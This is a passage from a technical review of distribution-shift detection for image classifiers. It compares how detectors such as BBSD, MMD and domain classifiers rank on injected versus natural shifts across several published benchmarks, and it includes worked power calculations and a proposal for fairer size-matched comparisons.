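| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.9% | 93.1% | 0.92 |
| All class probabilities (Doctor) | 85.2% | 89.9% | 0.96 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 84.6% | 89.2% | 0.92 |
| Top class probability | 83.6% | 89.0% | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 77.6% | 0.81 |
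| Size of gradient (GradNorm) | 49.7% | 67.4% | 0.91 |

The AUROC values are for windows of three images. With eight images, the combined score perfectly separates fully shifted windows from normal ones, so larger windows would hide the differences between methods.

The top class probability and Doctor are the best individual methods on ImageNet-C, but rank 12th and 10th out of 14 on ImageNet-R. GradNorm tracks accuracy fairly well on ImageNet-C but does no better than chance on ImageNet-R. The published ImageNet-C results cover only the three best and four worst methods. Whatever the order of the other seven, the rank correlation between the two datasets over all 14 is between about 0.1 and 0.4.

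Part of this disagreement must come from the change of measure. A classifier's top probability tends to fall as its accuracy falls, so it can follow accuracy closely along a stream of 64-image windows and still separate three-image windows poorly. The best ImageNet-C values, 0.95 and 0.96, also differ by much less than the spread between corruptions. The study therefore suggests that the ranking changes, but it can't show how much of the change comes from the type of shift.

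A comparison between its collected datasets avoids this problem because the measure stays the same. On ImageNet-R and OpenImage-O, the 14 methods rank almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. But Dadalto and colleagues also score single images from eight collections of unfamiliar content, where the order can reverse. Relative Mahalanobis distance comes first on the collection whose categories most resemble ImageNet's and last on a collection of textures. The rank correlation between these two collections is −0.77, even though neither contains altered images. Because rankings can reverse between natural datasets, as with the Detectron's baselines, a difference in ranking between injected noise and data from a new hospital would not show that injection was the cause.

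The type of shift seems to affect how detectors rank more than whether the shift is injected or natural. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, where every image is a real scan, BBSD was best at detecting changes in disease prevalence, and MMD on features was best at detecting changes of scanner.

An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can combine detectors. Fisher's method first converts each score into a p-value p_i, the share of source images that look at least as unusual by that score. For k scores it then calculates

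$$s=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i.$$

A score with p = 0.5, which indicates nothing unusual, adds 1.4 to the total, while one with p = 0.001 adds 13.8. One method with a very small p-value can therefore raise the total even if several others detect nothing unusual. The scores are correlated, so Dadalto and colleagues adjust the distribution they compare the total with, but this doesn't change the order of the images. The combination leads on ImageNet-R and leads or ties for first on the other two datasets, although its advantage on OpenImage-O is within the margin of error.

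Choosing a few good methods in advance is harder. The best set of four for the most distant unfamiliar categories shares no method with the best set for the closest ones. The medical study uses a simpler combination, running BBSD and MMD together and applying a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. A task with two classes then has three p-values instead of two, so each must fall below 0.017 rather than 0.025, which is a small drawback given that the combination covers both kinds of change.

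### Unaltered images in Failing Loudly

*Failing Loudly* ranks its detectors only on the ten injected shifts, but Rabanser and colleagues also ran them on unaltered images. One experiment takes MNIST as the source and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, as the target. They present the results as graphs of p-values and don't discuss which detector did best.

A second experiment uses COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from every side. The source has viewing angles from 0° to 175°, and the target has those from 180° to 355°. The detectors found this shift, and found none when the photographs were shuffled. The classifier's accuracy did not fall, so the shift is harmless. It is partly natural and partly injected, because the photographs are real but Rabanser and colleagues chose where to divide them. In deployment, a camera might well see objects from new angles,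 but rarely from exactly the opposite half of the circle.

The third experiment compares the official training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to have the same distribution. The domain classifier's most confident choices included many 6s, and the average 6 differs between the two sets. It leans slightly to the right in the training set and is more open and better centred in the test set. A KS test on the pixels of the 6s gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This difference was also harmless by the study's own check.

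These experiments show that the detectors can find natural differences, including ones people would overlook, but not whether BBSD would still rank first on such data. Two of the three shifts are harmless, so they test sensitivity to any difference rather than the ability to warn of lost accuracy.

### BBSD on CIFAR-10.1

Across papers, BBSD seems to do much worse on a natural shift. In *Failing Loudly*, it had the highest average detection rate, with 47% in windows of 50 images. Ginsberg and colleagues measured 12% on CIFAR-10.1 with the same number of images, not far above the 5% expected without a shift.

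The experiments differ in more than the type of shift. The 47% is an average over MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the 12% covers only CIFAR-10 images. The injected shifts often affect only a tenth or half of the images in a window, while every image in a CIFAR-10.1 window comes from the new collection. The two teams also trained separate classifiers, which alone could change how BBSD responds. The 47% also includes very obvious shifts, such as windows that contain only one class. BBSD detected medium noise in 10% of windows of 50 images and the small image change in 23%, so its 12% on CIFAR-10.1 is within the range of its results on injected shifts.

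A detector can also have a low detection rate and still rank high. The two studies share three types of detector: BBSD, MMD and the domain classifier. With 50 samples, BBSD detects 47% of the injected shifts, the best version of MMD detects 40%, and the domain classifier detects 11%. The order is the same at the new hospital in Camelyon17. On CIFAR-10.1, BBSD again ranks above the other two, which do no better than chance.

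The order changes on the heart patients' records, where the domain classifier comes first. Those records are not images, so the change does not show that BBSD loses its lead on natural images. The kernels also differ, as *Failing Loudly* used a fixed one and Ginsberg and colleagues used a trained one.

BBSD's rank on CIFAR-10.1 fell mainly because the later study included stronger competitors. Deep ensembles detected the shift several times as often as BBSD, but *Failing Loudly* did not test them. The two papers therefore don't show whether ensembles would also have beaten BBSD on the injected shifts.

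### A parallel from classifier accuracy

Researchers have studied the corresponding question for classifiers more thoroughly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as noise and simulated weather, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. A model counted as robust only if it did better on shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

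*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion than the earlier work, finding that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones. It studies networks that label every pixel in a street scene. Their performance on artificially corrupted images correlated very strongly with their performance on real photographs taken in adverse conditions, and even more strongly when the study used the corruption on which each network performed worst.

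The two results are compatible. Simulated fog resembles real fog more than it resembles a new set of images from the internet. Raw performance can also correlate because better networks do better on everything, an effect Taori and colleagues controlled for.

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy ImageNet classifiers lost on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and on four natural shifts, which included new photographs, video frames, renditions and sketches. The ranking of the models carried over between the two kinds of shift much better than the size of the improvement did. Over the 12 models in their table, the two losses have a correlation of 0.90, so the order is similar. But ResNet-50 lost 37 points on the corruptions and 25 on the natural shifts, while a model trained with two methods that make images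 more varied lost 20 on each. The second model thus lost 17 fewer points than ResNet-50 on corruptions but only 5 fewer on natural shifts.

This is only an analogy for detectors, because robustness and detection can conflict. Training a classifier until noise no longer affects its outputs makes it more robust but also prevents BBSD from detecting the noise.

The main experiment in Guillory and colleagues' study is a closer parallel because it uses MMD and domain classifiers. To predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images, they measured the distance between source and target features for a set of synthetic shifts, fitted a straight line relating distance to lost accuracy, and applied it to new shifts. Most distance measures gave useful predictions for other synthetic shifts but not for natural ones, where they did worse than taking the classifier's average confidence as its accuracy.

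The fall in average confidence between source and target predicted accuracy on both kinds of shift and reduced the prediction error on natural shifts by about 46%. It was the best method on both, while others that had looked useful on synthetic shifts failed on natural ones. But predicting accuracy is harder than detecting a shift, so a distance that cannot predict how many sketches a classifier will get wrong may still easily detect the shift to sketches.

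### What recent benchmarks leave out

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank one set of window-based detectors on both injected shifts and WILDS. Papers usually test new methods on only one kind of shift. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) reports that its improved domain-classifier test has the highest power on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise or a swirling distortion, but its image experiments include no natural shift. Nguyen and colleagues use natural shifts, but their results for deep-kernel MMD are identical to those of Ginsberg and colleagues at every window size. They probably reused the earlier numbers, so the agreement does not independently confirm the ranking.

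*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses iWildCam and FMoW from WILDS to test whether detectors flag individual photographs of unfamiliar species or types of building without flagging a familiar species at a new camera. A shift detector that correctly flagged the new camera would therefore do badly on this benchmark.

Medical imaging offers a more suitable design. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a study that tested an autoencoder and BBSD first on images from the arrival of COVID-19 and then on artificial samples with, for example, more men. The artificial shifts change the mix of real patients instead of altering images. A study of only two representations can show little more than whether their ranking changes between natural and artificial shifts.

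A researcher could run a fuller comparison on iWildCam with one classifier, one window size and one set of controls. She would add graded noise and blur to photographs from the old cameras, then compare how detectors rank on those with how they rank on photographs from the new cameras. The noise and blur would have to be about as hard to detect as the change of cameras, because detectors can't be ranked on a shift where they all score 100%, as they do on ImageNet-A. She would also need several natural shifts, to see whether rankings differ more between injected and natural shifts than between one natural shift and another.

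## Why injected shifts are often easier to detect, and when they are not

When injected shifts are easier to detect than natural ones, it is usually because of how researchers built the benchmark. They choose the size of the change, apply the same operation to every affected image, and often produce images unlike any in the source. They also compare against a random split of the same data and usually leave the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. Each of these choices could make detection easier, but natural shifts sometimes share these properties and injected shifts sometimes lack them.

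### Researchers choose the size

In windows of 10,000 images, BBSD detected 54% of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues class as small, 76% of the medium ones and all of the large ones. Their benchmark contains three small shifts, three medium and four large, so BBSD's average was 79%. Without the four large shifts, the same detector would have averaged about 65%.

Some small injected shifts are very hard to detect, such as the faint noise that BBSD usually misses even with 10,000 images. In the reproduction by Pullu and colleagues, KS tests on raw pixels did not detect the removal of half of class 0 in the typical trial until the window reached 10,000 images, and they missed the removal of a tenth even at that size. A benchmark made only of such cases would make injected shifts look harder to detect than natural ones, since the best detector needs only 10 to 20 images to detect the shift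 to a new hospital in Camelyon17.

Researchers also influence the size of the natural shifts in a benchmark by choosing which datasets to include. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. Differences in size can therefore make either injected or natural shifts easier to detect, and comparing average detection rates doesn't show whether injection itself makes any difference.

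### Changes that point the same way

An injection usually applies one operation to all affected images. If that operation moves some feature in the same direction each time, the changes add up over the window.

Suppose a detector compares the average brightness of source and target images, in units where brightness has a standard deviation of 1 across images. If an injection makes every target image brighter by 0.2, a test at α = 0.05 needs about 390 images each from source and target for 80% power. Now suppose a natural shift makes half of the target images brighter by 0.4 and the other half darker by 0.2. The typical image changes more than under the injection, but the average rises by only 0.1, so the test needs about 1,600 images each from source and target.

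The adversarial shift gives some evidence for this explanation, because its changes to any one pixel largely cancel over a window. In Pullu and colleagues' reproduction, the median p-value of the KS tests on raw pixels stayed above 0.05 at every window size and affected fraction, and it didn't fall steadily as the window grew. The changes do add up in the classifier's outputs, which BBSD tests, so a detector's success depends on what it measures. The evidence is indirect because neither the original study nor the reproduction varied the direction of a change while holding its size constant.

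Natural shifts can also have a common direction. Ginsberg and colleagues note that images from the new hospital in Camelyon17 have visibly higher contrast, which they attribute to different equipment and methods. A laboratory that stains every slide more strongly in effect applies one operation to all its images. Under this explanation, the relevant distinction is between systematic changes, such as a new scanner, and changes that vary from image to image, such as the weather, and either kind can be injected or natural.

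### Leaving the range of the source

Noise and blur can produce images that never occur in the source, but reweighting cannot, as the mixture formula shows. Noise and blur should therefore be easier to detect than reweighting. It takes 17,000 images to detect a 10% reduction in one class, which supports this.

But leaving the range of the source is neither sufficient nor necessary for a shift to be easy to detect. Faint noise creates images that are absent from the source, yet BBSD misses it because the classifier's outputs still look like those on source images. Conversely, BBSD detects windows that contain only class 0 in every trial with 20 or more images, including trials in which only a tenth of the images have also been rotated, shifted and enlarged. In a 20-image window, that leaves about 18 unaltered images of a familiar class.

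*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how far test images lie from a source dataset, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its benchmark, IS-OOD, draws the test images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and gives each one separate grades for semantic shift (a change in what the image shows) and covariate shift (here, a change in how it looks).

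To separate semantic shift from covariate shift, they use CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in the same space. They learn a rotation of CLIP's features that puts content in one half and appearance in the other. The training examples are captions that name the same object in different styles, or different objects in the same style. An image's semantic grade depends on its distance to the nearest source image in the content half, and its covariate grade depends on the corresponding distance in the appearance half. Each grade has eight levels.

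Eight outlier detectors were tested on these images. Detection improved as the content became less familiar, but for seven of the eight detectors it worsened as the appearance became less familiar. For the detector that uses the top class probability, AUROC rose by about 5.6 points per level of unfamiliar content and fell by about two points per level of unfamiliar appearance.

When Long and colleagues used generated images with more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, several detectors instead did better as the style became less familiar. The Mahalanobis distance lost 2.0 points per level on the collected images but gained 2.9 on the generated ones. Their explanation is that ImageNet already covers most of the styles in ImageNet-21K, so moderate changes only make the content harder to recognise, while an extreme style is unusual in itself.

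If this is right, leaving the range helps a detector, but a milder change in appearance can hide another change. Unfamiliar objects in slightly worse photographs could be harder to detect than unfamiliar objects alone. This is only suggestive for shift detectors, because the study scores single images and its generated images may differ from photographs in more than style.

### What a random split leaves out

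Rabanser and colleagues split their data at random, so the source sample and the unshifted control differ only by chance, and a small discrepancy is enough to trigger an alarm. Deployment data also vary between days, patients and slides, so an operator has to set a higher threshold to avoid constant alarms.

The earlier example of staining intensity shows how much power a test can lose this way. With a random split of the same slides, the test raised an alarm when the average intensities differed by more than 0.088. If the operator allows for ordinary differences between slides, the threshold rises to about 0.33. If staining intensity then increased by 0.15, the test would detect the change about 92% of the time in the random-split benchmark, but only about 14% of the time on new slides.

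An experiment by Pullu and colleagues shows what can happen without a random split. They used a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's product recommendations. The table had no usable outcome, and 148 of its 158 numeric columns contained only zeros, so they constructed a label from the remaining columns. Rule A marks a row positive if a product collection has any visual similarity to a given item, and rule B does so for any textual similarity. The two rules disagree on 57% of rows.

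The injection switched some rows from rule A to rule B without changing their inputs. The researchers divided the table into 50 consecutive stretches of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample. Each injection began 60% of the way through the table and was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. At its peak, a strong injection changed about 26% of the labels in a stretch, and a weak one changed about 1.4%. Across the whole table, the weak injections changed 0.29% to 0.57% of labels.

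The tests compared ten input columns and the constructed label together, so they could respond directly to a change in the labels. The table gives the share of stretches that set off an alarm, averaged over the four versions. The first column also averages over strong and weak injections.

| Test | No injected change | Strong injection | Weak injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each column | 100% | 100% | 100% |
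| KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast approximation of MMD | 3.2% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Average distance along random directions | 10.0% | 82.7% | 13.7% |

The first three tests raise an alarm almost everywhere, so their alarms give no information about the injection. The other two detect most of the strong injections but do not distinguish weak ones from no injection. The detection rates are imprecise because each setting was run only once. For example, the fast MMD test detected 20 of 21 stretches with a sudden strong change, which is compatible with a true rate from 77% to 99%.

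Pullu and colleagues trace the failure of the per-column KS test to two identifier columns, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with about 183,000. The reference sample was the first 10,000 rows of a separate table, while each comparison used the first 20,000 rows of a stretch. The identifiers differed systematically between the two samples, which produced a KS gap of about 0.20 whether or not the labels had changed. With samples of this size, a gap of about 0.02 on any column triggers an alarm. The changed labels produced a gap of about 0.06, but the test's statistic is the largest gap across columns, so it reflected the identifiers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the identifiers themselves from that of the unequal sampling. Separating them would require drawing both samples the same way or leaving the identifiers out.

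This explanation covers only one of the three failures. The researchers suggest that the Gaussian MMD test failed because they estimated the kernel's width separately for each stretch, so it varied by a few percent. That variation seems too small to cause alarms almost everywhere, since a permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate for any fixed width. More likely, the reference rows really did differ from the rows in each stretch, because of either the sampling or variation in the data. The researchers offer no specific cause for the third failure, though random projections mix the identifiers into every number the test examines.

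The experiment therefore shows that a test can work well on a random split and fail when the reference and control come from different places, not that natural variation alone makes three of the five tests fail. The same Gaussian MMD code had closely matched the published results on *Failing Loudly*'s randomly split images.

One alarm did come from a real difference in the data. In one unaltered stretch, the average collection was 19% larger than in the reference, and the similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. The neighbouring stretches differed from the reference by less than 2%. The fast MMD test's statistic jumped in that stretch in every run, which seems to account for the test's entire false-alarm rate. The benchmark counts this correct alarm as false because nobody had injected a shift.

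That stretch also raised the fast test's threshold. The researchers set the threshold from 29 unaltered stretches instead of using a standard p-value, which probably explains much of the test's advantage over the Gaussian version. The statistic for the unusual stretch was about 20 times the average, so the other 28 must have averaged roughly 0.00006, about a fiftieth of the 0.003 threshold. With a lower threshold, the test might have caught gradual changes sooner, but probably not the weak injections. The weak injections changed an eighteenth as many labels as the strong ones, so by the squared rule for diluted shifts their squared MMD was more than 300 times smaller.

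### When the relation to the outcome changes

Adding a little noise to a picture of a 7 doesn't change the correct answer, so benchmarks that alter only the inputs contain no concept shift. But WhyShift attributes most of the accuracy lost in its natural shifts between places to concept shift. Including concept shift in the benchmarks would make detection look harder, because a test that receives only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift.

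Injecting a concept shift doesn't make it easier to detect. Pullu and colleagues used 20 artificial streams of pure concept shift, drawn from five families. Tests on one input at a time detected none of the changes in four of the families, and detected changes in the fifth only because a flaw in the data generator also rescaled the class column.

The kernel and projection tests detected the changes in all five families, but they received the class labels as well as the inputs. KS tests on each column also received the labels and still failed in two families. The successful tests may have responded to a change in the class proportions, in how the classes relate to the inputs, or both. An operator still waiting for outcomes could not run any of these tests on real labels.

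The absence of concept shift therefore makes many injected benchmarks easier, but it matters less where, as in WhyShift, the inputs change as well.

### Why a new hospital can be easy to detect

A new hospital may change the stain, scanner, focus, magnification and patient mix at once, while added noise mainly changes fine texture. Several modest differences together can be easier to detect than one.

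Suppose each of ten image properties moves by 0.3 standard deviations, and the operator has a very large reference sample. A test on the average of one property needs about 87 images for 80% power at α = 0.05. If the ten properties vary independently, a chi-squared test on all ten averages needs only about 18 images, even though the operator doesn't specify in advance how each one will move. The advantage is smaller if the properties overlap, for instance because a stronger stain also raises the contrast.

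This may be why the Detectron needs so few patches to detect the shift to the new hospital, although overlapping patches may exaggerate its success. BBSD has more difficulty, detecting the shift in 16% of windows of 10 patches and 38% of windows of 20. It tests only the outputs of a two-class classifier, so most differences between the hospitals can affect it only through the predicted probability of a tumour.

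The differences don't have to be obvious in any single property. Ginsberg and colleagues plotted each of the nine measurements in the heart patients' records and described the source and target distributions as visually similar. Yet the domain classifier detected the shift almost every time with 50 patients. The filled-in values may have helped, but the classifier may also have combined several slight differences or found a change in how the measurements vary together.

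### How to compare shifts of the same size

A fair comparison would match an injected shift with a natural one of the same size, then measure how often each detector detects each shift in windows of equal length. Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Ginsberg and colleagues did this. Such a comparison is difficult because the size of a shift is hard to define.

One option is to match shifts by loss of accuracy, which operators care about most, but shifts that lower accuracy by similar amounts can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. In the Detectron study, CIFAR-10.1 lowered accuracy by 10 points, and BBSD detected it in 12% of windows of 50 images. The new hospital lowered accuracy by 12 points, and BBSD detected it in 87% of windows of the same size. Both shifts are natural, so injection cannot explain the difference.

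In this invented example, a classifier is right on 90% of chest X-rays. One hospital buys a new scanner, and accuracy falls to 80%. The scanner makes images look so different that a domain classifier can tell old images from new ones 90% of the time. At a second hospital, the classifier is right on every X-ray except those that show a pacemaker, where it is always wrong. The share of patients with a pacemaker rises from 10% to 20%, so accuracy again falls from 90% to 80%. The best a domain classifier can do here is guess "new" when it sees a pacemaker and "old" otherwise, which is right on 90% of the old images and 20% of the new ones, for an average of 55%.

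| | New scanner | More pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed classifier's accuracy | 90% to 80% | 90% to 80% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 90% | 55% |
| Test images for 80% power | 8 | about 620 |

Half of the test images come from the source and half from the target. For the scanner, the test raises an alarm if the domain classifier is right on at least seven of the eight images. This happens 81% of the time with a shift and 3.5% of the time without one. Detecting the pacemakers requires nearly 80 times as many test images. Neither count includes the images needed to train the domain classifier.

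The pacemaker example is the hardest possible covariate shift with a 10-point loss, at least for an ideal domain classifier. Let a(x) be the probability that the deployed classifier is right on input x, which stays the same under covariate shift. Let TV, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target give to any set of inputs. Then

$$\text{accuracy loss}=\int a(x)\,[p(x)-q(x)]\,dx\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

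$$\text{best domain accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A loss of 10 points thus implies that some domain classifier could be right at least 55% of the time. A classifier trained on a small sample may do much worse, and the 55% minimum does not apply under concept shift.

A shift can change the inputs a lot and still barely reduce accuracy. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, and it was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested between −5° and 85°. A shift to digits rotated by 10°, 30°, 50° and 70° would therefore have almost no effect on accuracy, but a domain classifier could probably learn to recognise the new angles.

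The alternative is to match shifts by how well a domain classifier, trained on large samples of source and target data, can tell the two apart. The researcher adjusts the strength of the injection until the classifier does this equally well for both shifts. This removes the difference in size as far as that classifier can measure it. Comparing the domain-classifier test's performance on the two shifts would then reveal little, because the matching has made them about equally hard for it to detect. The comparison is more informative for BBSD, MMD and other detectors that measure something else.

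The injected shift also has to affect the same fraction of images as the natural one. A domain accuracy of 55% can result from an unmistakable mark on a tenth of the target images or from a slight change to all of them, and an outlier detector would find the first much more easily. If every target image in the natural shift comes from a new hospital, the injection should also alter every image.

On Camelyon17, a researcher could raise the contrast of held-out slides from the old hospitals until a domain classifier distinguishes them from other source slides as accurately as it distinguishes the new hospital's slides. She would keep whole slides together in the controls and measure detection power with 10, 20 and 50 patches. She would then repeat the experiment with the contrast set to cause the same accuracy loss as the new hospital. If the contrast shift were easier to detect than the hospital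 shift in both experiments, the size of the shift alone could not explain the difference. A likely reason would be that contrast changes in the same way in every image.

She would need to try more than one injection. Research on classifier accuracy suggests that the choice of injection matters, although it doesn't test detectors. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some sets of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, no single synthetic shift correlated strongly with all the natural ones. A contrast change that imitates a new hospital well may therefore be a poor substitute for a new camera.
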